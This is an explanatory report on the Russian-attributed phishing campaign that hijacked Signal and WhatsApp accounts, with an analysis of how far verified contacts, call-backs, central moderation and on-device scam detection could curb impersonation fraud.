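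Another method was reported in October 2025. An account with a name like "Signal Support" would claim that someone had tried to get into the user's account, and ask for a verification code. *Numerous journalists targeted in attack via Signal Messenger*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org in January 2026, explains that Signal had texted the code because the attackers were registering the victim's number on their own device. The code alone didn't let them see the victim's contacts and groups, so they also needed the PIN. Once they had it, they could lock the owner out by changing it and turning on registration lock. None of the victims that netzpolitik.org knew of had handed over a code.

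On 6 February 2026, Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, and its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued a joint warning, *Phishing über Messengerdienste*, that compared two ways attackers gain access to messaging accounts. In a full takeover, the victim loses access and the attackers receive new messages but can't read old ones. If the victim scans a QR code that links the attackers' device, the attackers also get the past 45 days of messages. The victim can still use the account and usually doesn't notice at first. With either method, the attackers can write to the victim's contacts in the victim's name.

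The Dutch intelligence service AIVD and its military counterpart warned of the same methods on WhatsApp as well as Signal, and confirmed that Dutch government employees were among the victims. In the United States, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) put the number of compromised accounts worldwide in the thousands. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

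*Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that investigators at Amnesty International found a tool the attackers used and saw more than 13,700 phone numbers in its database in January. The figure counts potential victims, not stolen accounts. When people fell for the messages, the attackers took their contacts and wrote to those contacts next.

In *Signal Phishing Attack*, Bernhard (2026) names Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, as a victim. Reuter cites media reports that two government ministers and Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, also fell for the attack. The interior ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia assumed that many more cases had gone unreported, according to the University of Münster's *Warning about attacks using messaging services* (2026).

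The Dutch services and the FBI attribute the campaign to the Russian state. German federal prosecutors opened an espionage investigation, which was still going on in September, according to *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* (Bernhard, 2026). By then the FBI had seized 26 web addresses connected with the attacks, and the United States was offering up to $10 million for information about the people behind them.

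### The recovery key and the November messages

FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warned that in June the attackers' fake support accounts began telling people to turn on Signal's backups and then paste their recovery key into the chat. With that key, the attackers could take over the account and also read its past messages, which they couldn't do after an ordinary takeover.

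A stolen recovery key also still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, and the attackers might use it to take over that account too. Victims therefore have to generate a new key, which prevents further downloads but can't undo earlier ones. This matters because the official advice in Germany was for victims to change their PIN, delete the account and start again, according to heise online's *Signal phishing attacks*.

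Another wave of attacks began in France in mid-October 2026 and reached Germany in November. This time many messages seemed to come from friends or colleagues. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) describes a French lawyer who received one that appeared to be from a good friend he often discussed politics with. Other messages, sent in the name of a German journalist, offered interesting news about the Ukraine negotiations and a link disguised as a Google Meet call. The link led to a page meant to trick people into adding the attackers' device to their Telegram accounts.

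Loupia (2026), in *Cyberattaques russes*, reported that the messages came from the hacked accounts of people the targets knew. But according to InternetUA, Bastian Obermayer, one of the journalists behind the Panama Papers, recognised the trap from a misspelling in the sender's name, which suggests a lookalike account. The attackers probably used both kinds of account. Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist and another target named in Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists, targeting Christo Grozev* (2026), noticed mistakes in the English and fragments of Russian on the fake page. At least one attack succeeded, against the head of a cybersecurity company.

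### What the victims' contacts could have seen

The two original methods differ most in the traces they leave. After a full takeover, the attackers' device has a new identity key, so Signal shows the victim's contacts a notice that the safety number has changed. BfV and BSI advise anyone who sees that notice to ask the person about it through another channel. WhatsApp users see such a notice only if they have turned it on.

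A linked Signal device uses the account's existing identity key, so the safety number stays the same. WhatsApp gives each linked device its own key, but once the owner's phone has approved a device, WhatsApp normally treats it as part of the account and doesn't warn contacts. The victim can see an attacker's device in the app's list of linked devices. Another sign, according to BfV and BSI, is that messages appear as read before the owner has opened them.

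| Method | What contacts could see | What the victim could see | Past messages exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and PIN given to fake support | A changed safety number | Loss of access | None |
| Attackers' device linked to the account | Usually nothing | An extra device in the settings | The last 45 days on Signal |
| Recovery key stolen, backup read | Nothing | Probably nothing | Everything in the backup |
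| Recovery key used to take over the account | A changed safety number, if the device gets a new identity key | Loss of access | Everything in the backup |
| Attackers' device linked to Telegram | Nothing in ordinary chats | An extra device in the settings | Ordinary chats |

(FBI and CISA do not address whether contacts see a change when attackers use a recovery key to take over an account. Ordinary Telegram chats aren't end-to-end encrypted, so contacts have no key to compare.)

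Even a visible change could cast suspicion on the wrong person. Heise online's *Signal attacks* explains that after a takeover, the attackers often moved the account to a different phone number. According to CyberInsider, the attackers had told victims in advance that they would need to register again, so many did so without realising they were opening a new account. The thief then had the account with the old conversations and group memberships, while the real owner looked like a newcomer.

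AIVD therefore tells users to look for people who appear twice in a group, under the same or a slightly different name. If the person can't confirm by email or telephone that both accounts are legitimate, the group's administrator should remove both and let the real owner ask to rejoin. Attackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" to avoid attention. Signal notifies the group when a member changes their name, but not when a member deletes their account, so a notice that someone is now called "Deleted account" reveals the attack.

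*Numerous journalists targeted in attack via Signal Messenger* recommends a phone call or, better, a video call to check a changed safety number. The call should go to the person's usual phone number, because after a takeover the thief would receive calls made through Signal.

### Intact encryption and stolen accounts

The FBI and CISA emphasise that the attackers compromised individual accounts, not the apps or their encryption. Supporters of device keys can point out that well-resourced state hackers asked people for their PINs, presumably because this was easier than substituting keys or reading messages in transit. They can also argue that the changed safety number was a true warning, and that contacts who checked it through another channel would have discovered the theft.

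The critics can reply that this didn't help the people who received the next message. It came from the account of someone they knew, often in a conversation they already trusted. If the attackers had linked a device, the account's safety number was also correct. The campaign got this far using only text messages, and cloned voices or fluent AI-written English would have removed some of the clues that gave it away.

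Both sides have a point, but the campaign is stronger evidence about recovery than about keys. A hijacker needed a code, a PIN, a QR scan or a recovery key, all of which exist to let people use their account on another device. Apps could make these harder to misuse without changing the encryption.

Whittaker announced that Signal would show extra warnings on a first message from an unknown number and would no longer let users accept the contact with one tap, Reuter reports. The changes in May included a "Name not verified" notice and an extra confirmation step, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings*. Signal's *Staying Safe from Phishing Scams and Impersonation* states that staff never ask for a PIN or recovery key in a chat, and that the company's one official channel doesn't accept replies.

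These measures are well suited to countering fake support accounts, which must contact their targets as strangers. They do much less against the November messages that came from hijacked accounts, because users get no unknown-contact warning about a friend they have already accepted. A warning shown when the user is about to link a device or copy a recovery key would work no matter who sent the request. It would need to include a specific question, such as whether someone else told the user to do this.

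### Catching a stolen key in use

A thief who has copied a private key can still use it after the owner removes any malware from the phone. *DECIM*, by Yu, Ryan and Cremers, proposes a way for owners to discover that someone else is using their key.

DECIM relies on an append-only log, as key transparency does, but Bob's devices add to it almost every day. All his devices hold the same long-term signing key, and each of them also has a temporary key for receiving messages:

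1. The first time Bob opens the app each day, his phone creates a temporary key for the next day, signs it with the long-term key, and sends it to the log.
2. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone fetches the current temporary keys for all his devices, checks that they are in the log, and encrypts the message with each of them.
3. Bob's phone checks that the log contains the key it created, and shows him a list of his devices with the time each one last updated its key.

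Suppose Mallory uses malware to copy Bob's long-term key on Monday, and Bob removes the malware on Wednesday. Mallory then loses access to the temporary keys his phone creates. To intercept his later messages, she has to sign a temporary key of her own and add it to the log, since Alice's phone won't use it otherwise. Bob's phone then finds an entry it didn't make and warns him.

If the malware is still on the phone, Bob can't rely on it to warn him. But his tablet might show that the phone was active on a day he had left it switched off. This is why Yu and colleagues consider having several devices an advantage, although each extra device also gives attackers another place to break in.

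The guarantee depends on how long a temporary key may last. With a typical limit of about two days, it covers messages sent at least two days after Bob has cleaned his phone and at least two days before the next infection. Yu and colleagues calculate that a phone would need to download only 2.2 KB of extra data for the check, even after 100 years with a billion users who each have three devices.

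DECIM can't protect messages that arrive while Mallory has that day's temporary keys. If she controls a phone that Bob uses every day, its activity will look normal in his list. The guarantee also covers only messages sent to Bob, so it doesn't apply to messages Mallory sends in his name, though she would have to leave an entry in the log to keep reading the replies.

A device list that the owner sees regularly might have exposed some of the devices linked in 2025 and 2026, because an unfamiliar device would have appeared in it. Signal has such a list, but users have to look for it in the settings. In DECIM, Bob adds a device by typing a passphrase, so a scammer who obtained the passphrase could add one too. Bob would have a chance to notice the new device. If he did, he would have to create a new long-term key and give it to his contacts, who would again have to decide whether it was really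 his.

### Would an app without phone numbers have done better?

An app without phone numbers would have prevented the takeovers that relied on text messages. Session, for example, has no verification code for a scammer to request and no phone number for someone else to register. Avoiding phone numbers also prevents problems unrelated to phishing. Shelton, in *What journalists need to know about Signal account safety* (2026), notes that when a person loses access to their Signal account, somebody else may take over their username or, in rarer cases, their phone number. Newsrooms have lost control of Signal contact details this way, and some of the people who obtained the details have misused them.

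An app that requires an invitation would also have stopped the fake support accounts from writing to strangers. The attackers would have had to make first contact by email or phone, which is harder to do with 13,700 people.

However, a scammer can pose as the app's support desk even if the app doesn't have one. The thefts of recovery keys show that some people will hand over a long secret if they think they are protecting their messages. Revealing a seed phrase is more dangerous than revealing a text-message code. The code expires, and the safety number changes when a thief uses it. If a thief restores Alice's identity from her seed phrase, her contacts see the same key as before, and there may be no company that can cut off the thief's device.

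An app without phone numbers would also have been vulnerable to fake device links if it let users add a second device. Briar allows only one device, which would have prevented these links, but its users lose their identity if that device breaks. An invitation system would not have blocked the messages from friends' hijacked accounts either, because the targets had accepted those friends long before.

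A waiting period would help in both kinds of app. If someone tried to move Alice's account to a new device, the app could alert her existing devices and wait three days before completing the move. Alice could cancel it if she still had her phone. If she had lost her phone, she would have to wait to move her account, and if someone had stolen it, the thief could cancel her request. Approval from a few friends who had met her in person could settle that dispute, and the thief would then have to deceive her friends as well as Alice.

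## How much large-scale impersonation could verified contacts stop?

Verified contacts protect people who already know each other, so how much fraud they could prevent depends on how often scammers pose as someone the victim knows rather than approaching as strangers. Some of the most detailed figures come from the United States, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public.

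The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime in 2025. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

### Most of the money goes to strangers

Investment scammers usually approach strangers. In cryptocurrency fraud, the largest type, they make contact through a text message, a social media site, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon move the conversation to a messaging app. The victim may join a group of supposed experts and see fake profits on a fake trading site. AI lets a scammer run thousands of these conversations, each worded differently, and produce videos of celebrities or chief executives recommending the investment. The victim's phone has no earlier key for the expert or the celebrity,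 so it has nothing to compare a new key with.

The victim is more likely to already have a key for the real person when the scammer poses as a relative, an executive or a supplier. The FBI classes executive and supplier impersonation as business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated accounts to get a company to send them money. It counts fake family emergencies, which it calls distress scams, together with romance fraud.

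| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses | Would the victim already have a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | Rarely |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | Possibly, for a colleague or regular supplier |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | Rarely |
| Romance and family emergencies | 626 | $19.0 million | Possibly for a relative, not for a new romance |
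| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | Rarely |

Distress scams made up just over $5 million of the $19.0 million. Distress scams and business email compromise together caused about $35 million in losses where the victim might have had a key, or 4% of the AI-related total.

All these figures are rough. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, so a fake investment in an "AI trading program" could count even if the scammer used no AI. Its breakdown by type also adds up to only $799 million, leaving $95 million unassigned.

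Under-reporting is probably a bigger problem. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that victims of fraud often don't report it, and that those who do may not know AI played a part. The FBI makes the same point by comparing the $632 million with the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment fraud overall. The undercount may be worse for investment fraud than for family emergencies, because an investor may never find out that a chatbot wrote the messages, while a father who pays and then reaches his real son learns that the voice was fake. If so, the true share involving a known contact is below 4%.

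### A model with four inputs

A simple model can show what would have to be true for verified contacts to make a large difference. It needs four inputs:

- *k* is the share of losses in which the scammer posed as someone the victim already knew.
- *p* is the share of people who have set up verified contacts.
- *t* is the share of those frauds that come from the contact's real account or device, where the key is correct.
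- *h* is the share of the remaining cases in which the victim insists on using the verified conversation before paying.

Both people in a pair need to have set up verified contacts. If people decide independently, the chance that both have done so is *p* × *p*, so:

share of losses prevented = *k* × *p*² × (1 − *t*) × *h*

For *k*, the low case uses the 4% above. The high case assumes that the unassigned $95 million also went to people posing as known contacts, which would raise the share to about 15%. Business email compromise also makes up about 15% of all losses reported to the FBI, whether or not AI was involved. The other three inputs are guesses. The FBI lists $359.7 million in losses from "account takeover", but links it to a warning about criminals posing as bank support staff, so it can't be used to estimate how often scammers write from a friend's hijacked messaging account.

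| Input | Low case | High case | Effect of changing only this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known contact (*k*) | 4% | 15% | 3.75 times as much prevented |
| Adoption (*p*) | 10% | 80% | 64 times |
| Real account or device (*t*) | 50% | 10% | 1.8 times |
| Insisting on the verified conversation (*h*) | 25% | 80% | 3.2 times |
| **Losses prevented** | **0.005%, or $45,000** | **6.9%, or $62 million** | |

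Adoption has by far the largest effect because the formula squares it. If one person in ten takes part, only one pair in a hundred is protected. But *k* limits the total benefit, so even if everyone took part, nobody lost an account and everyone followed the rule, verified contacts would prevent at most 15% of these losses in the high case and 4% in the low one.

The assumption that people decide independently is too pessimistic for families and companies, which tend to adopt things together. If the 10% consisted of complete groups whose members mostly hear from one another, nearly 10% of the relevant pairs would be protected instead of 1%, and the low estimate would rise to about $450,000. A company can also require all its staff to use verified contacts, and it has good reason to, since the average AI-related complaint about business email compromise involved a loss of about $224,000. Suppliers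 are harder to include because the company has no authority over them.

In one sense adoption is already high, because WhatsApp users' phones store their contacts' keys. Few people have compared safety numbers, but that matters little here, since a scammer who writes from a new number appears in a new conversation whether or not anyone has checked the old one. Most users lack the habit of treating a request as unproven until it arrives in the old conversation. With *p* at 80% and the other inputs at their low values, verified contacts would prevent 0.3% of losses. Raising *h* from 25% to 80%, which requires no new users or keys, would increase this to 1%.

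### Free keys and costly introductions

Critics of systems without a central company point out that new keys are free, and a phone can generate one in a fraction of a second. In an app such as Session, where the public key is the address, a scammer can therefore create a million addresses in a day and switch to another whenever users block one. Requiring a phone number is only a modest obstacle, but a number takes money or effort to obtain, and the company running a centralised app can ban it.

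Supporters of invitation-only apps reply that an address is useless if nobody will accept a message from it. The scammer has to persuade each target separately, over some other channel, to scan a code or type one in. Both arguments fit into one formula:

cost per target = (cost of an identity ÷ targets reached before a ban) + cost of first contact

Suppose a scammer can buy a phone number for $2 and message 100 people before the company bans the number, at almost no cost per message. Each target then costs 2 cents. An identity in an invitation-only app is free, but suppose an AI system has to phone each target at 20 cents a call, and one person in 20 accepts the invitation. Each accepted contact then costs $4, 200 times as much.

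A cost of $4 per contact is a weak deterrent compared with what a scammer can earn. The average AI-related complaint about investment fraud involved a loss of about $145,000. If a scammer could expect that much from each success, spending $4 per contact would pay off as long as more than one contact in 36,000 fell for the fraud. Scammers have other costs, such as laundering the money, so the success rate they need is higher. AI makes the price of a convincing introduction even less of a barrier, as it does for personalised fraud in general.

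The larger benefit of invitations is that people can refuse them. In the example, 19 of the 20 people who are phoned never see a message in the app. An impostor who wants to pose as Alice must also first find out that Bob knows her.

Invitations do much less against investment fraud, because the victims often want to get in touch. Someone who has seen a famous investor promise high returns in an advertisement will scan a QR code to join the group. Scammers already have to move their victims from social media to a messaging app, and scanning a code would add a few seconds to that step.

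### Calls, email and two cheaper checks

If impersonation became harder inside messaging apps, scammers could concentrate on other channels, which many of them already use. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports that people lost $3.5 billion in 2025 to scammers posing as someone else, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The scammers reached them through texts, phone calls, email, social media and search results, and some of the costliest cases began with a fake bank security alert. Family-emergency scams are especially suited to phone calls, because hearing someone cry leaves the victim little time to think.

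Scammers could switch to phone calls, which would work on people who trust the app and assume that a call from a familiar voice is equally safe, but not on those who move every request for money back to the verified conversation. If one family always checks, scammers can also call another, so total losses would fall by less than the model predicts.

Two older checks also work across channels and need no special app. A family can agree on a code word that anyone asking for money in an emergency must give. Or the person who gets the request can hang up and call back on a number they already had.

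| Check | Cloned voice on a phone call | Hijacked messaging account | Who has to prepare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified conversation | Works if the victim moves the request there | Fails | Both people | The key stays correct if a thief links a device |
| Family code word | Works | Works unless the word is in the chat history | Both people | An impostor can coax it out of a relative |
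| Calling back on a known number | Works | Usually works | Only the person receiving the request | The real person may not answer |

The code word is free, but people have to remember it, perhaps years later and while frightened. A scammer might claim to be too badly hurt to remember it. The scammer could also call the son first, in the father's voice, and get the word from him. Unlike a rotating code, the word would then keep working for the scammer until the family changed it.

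Calling back has a mathematical advantage, because only the potential victim has to adopt it. The share of people protected is therefore *p* and not *p*². With the low-case inputs, and assuming that 5% of calls back fail to expose the impostor:

4% × 10% × 95% × 25% ≈ 0.1%, or about $850,000

That is 19 times the estimate for verified contacts, with the same number of people taking part.

The phone number must come from an earlier bill, a contract or the address book, because a fake supplier invoice may list the scammer's number and a fake bank alert nearly always includes a number to call. A thief can also take over the real number by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025, fewer than one in a thousand of its total, so the risk is mostly to people whom a thief has singled out.

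Verified contacts still have some advantages over a phone call. Bob can check a conversation while Alice is asleep, and a company that makes hundreds of payments a day can't easily ring someone about each one. But if a call reaches Alice's phone, Bob can safely be assumed to recognise her when she answers. For most families, agreeing to call back is easier than verifying contacts and protects against more attacks.

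### What a company can ban

A central company can help protect people who have no earlier relationship to rely on, because it can notice when thousands of new accounts behave in the same way and close them. WhatsApp took down 6.8 million accounts linked to scammers in the first half of 2025, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. Many belonged to scam centres in South East Asia, where organised criminals often use forced labour.

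Meta's other services have similar programmes. In 2025, Meta removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts because of links to scam centres, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). It also removed 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim.

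A platform with a central view of its accounts can act against scammers in bulk. Sun (2026) reports in *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* that, after a tip-off from the Singapore police, Meta found millions of dormant "shell pages" on Facebook and Instagram that scammers had prepared for later use, and took action against 3.64 million of them in July. SimpleX relays have no user identifiers, which protects people's privacy but also prevents anyone from seeing that one sender is behind a thousand conversations.

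Governments can also ask a company to close accounts. In Pakistan, Meta closed 176,000 WhatsApp accounts at the telecoms regulator's request, according to Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026). The accounts used phone numbers that their owners had given up or that phone companies had reassigned, and they had become a major source of fraud. An app without phone numbers avoids this problem, but a regulator would also have no list of accounts to send the company.

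These totals don't measure how much fraud the removals prevented. A large number could mean that Meta has become better at finding scammers or that it has more of them to find. Scammers had probably already used some of the accounts to defraud people, and may have replaced others the same day. According to FTC data, Americans still reported losing more money in 2025 to scams that started on Facebook than on any other social network, with WhatsApp and Instagram a distant second and third. Investment scams that began on social media cost them $1.1 billion.

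### The disputed figures on WhatsApp takeovers

A central company can also fail to protect its users, and outsiders may have no way to find out. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in 2025 and alleged that hackers were taking over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022. By 2024, according to the complaint, takeovers were locking as many as 400,000 users out of their accounts each day (Schneier, 2025, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*). Baig also alleged that almost 1,500 engineers could steal user data, including contact lists, without detection, according to the fraud news site Frank on Fraud (2025).

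Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations covered by US whistleblower law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could file the case again. The judge did not rule on the number of stolen accounts, so Baig's figures remain neither proved nor disproved.

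If thieves did take over 100,000 accounts a day, that would be 36.5 million a year, or about one in 80 if WhatsApp has 3 billion users. The earlier example, in which a changed key was followed by a request for money, assumed that thieves register one account in 1,000 each year, and gave a 60% chance that the request came from a thief. At one in 80, the chance would be about 95%. Bob would then have much better reason to act on the warning, but a larger share of impersonation might also come from real accounts, where a known key helps least.

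The higher figure, 400,000 a day, is harder to believe because it would mean that one user in 20 loses access every year. That is plausible only if the complaint's figure includes the same people repeatedly or includes short lockouts.

### Blocking scammers without a centre

Networks without a central company rely on server operators or users to keep scammers out. On Matrix, whoever runs a server can close accounts on it and refuse messages from other servers. But as with email, a scammer can move to a server with looser rules or set one up. Apps such as SimpleX and Delta Chat leave users to decide which contacts to accept.

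These measures protect the person who uses them, but not the scammer's next target. If Bob recognises a scammer on WhatsApp and reports the account, the company can close it for everyone. If he blocks a key in an app with no central operator, the scammer can still write to Carol. Users could share lists of bad keys, but the scammer can make new keys faster than anyone can list them. Scammers could also report honest users, and somebody would have to decide whom to believe.

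Scam detection could also move onto the phone. In August, Meta (2026) published a technical overview of Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature it was testing with a limited number of users. The phone downloads a small machine learning model that examines the wording and structure of messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. If the messages resemble a known scam, the user sees a warning that the sender can't see, and can then block the sender, report the chat or carry on. WhatsApp doesn't receive the messages unless the user chooses to share them.

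This design borrows a safeguard from key transparency. A company that could send one user a special model might use it to look for something other than scams. Meta therefore records every version in a public, append-only log before any phone downloads it. Cloudflare signs each version, and the phone rejects any model that is unsigned or missing from the log. Phones also request the model anonymously, so the server can't identify the user.

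An app with no central company could copy much of this, but not the training data. Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported to WhatsApp, and a decentralised network would need someone else to collect such reports. Meta publishes the model so that researchers can confirm that it checks only for scams, but a scammer could also use it to test messages and have an AI system rewrite them until they pass.

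Meta's Scam Alert ignores people in the user's contacts. The FBI's figures suggest that strangers take most of the money, so it was more useful for Meta to start with them. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, criticises the omission of contacts, which it calls "exactly where the most dangerous scams lie", and a message from a friend's hijacked account can be more convincing than one from a stranger. A more serious gap is that a victim who saves the scammer as a contact may stop getting warnings, and people often save the number of someone they have been talking to for weeks.

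Scam Alert and verified contacts therefore suit different cases, and an app could use both. WhatsApp now also warns users when a request to link a device looks suspicious, and shows where the request comes from. These warnings could reduce the number of hijacked accounts (*t* in the model), which checking for a known key or scanning strangers' messages would not detect.

### A trial that could measure the effect

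The experiments by Schröder, Häring, Vaziripour and their colleagues tested whether people could complete a check or recognise a false key. They didn't track who lost money in daily life, so they can't give a value for *h* or show how scammers would adapt.

A field trial could do so by assigning families at random to four groups. The first would set up verified contacts and agree to move any request for money into the verified conversation. The second would set up verified contacts without agreeing to that rule, to show whether the contacts help on their own. The third would agree to call back on a known number. The fourth would receive only the usual advice about scams. Members of a family would have to be in the same group, since a verified contact needs two people.

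The difficulty is that serious fraud is rare. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of families in two groups who lose money to someone posing as a person they know. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about this many families:

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

If one family in 1,000 normally loses money to impersonators each year, and verified contacts halve that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 families in each group for a year to detect the difference. Banks or a messaging company could run a trial that large, and bank records would also show losses that people were too embarrassed to report.

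A cheaper trial could simulate attacks. Families would agree that they might receive a fake request for money within the next six months, perhaps in a relative's cloned voice. The researchers would stop the exchange before anyone paid and record whether the person had checked that the request was real. If 30% of families with ordinary advice would have paid, compared with 15% of those with verified contacts, about 120 families in each group would be enough to detect the difference. People who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so the researchers should wait several months before the first call and compare the groups with each other instead of treating 30% as the rate in ordinary life.

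The large trial should also record losses among the participants' friends and relatives who didn't take part. If their losses rose while the protected families' losses fell, scammers would just have moved to easier targets.
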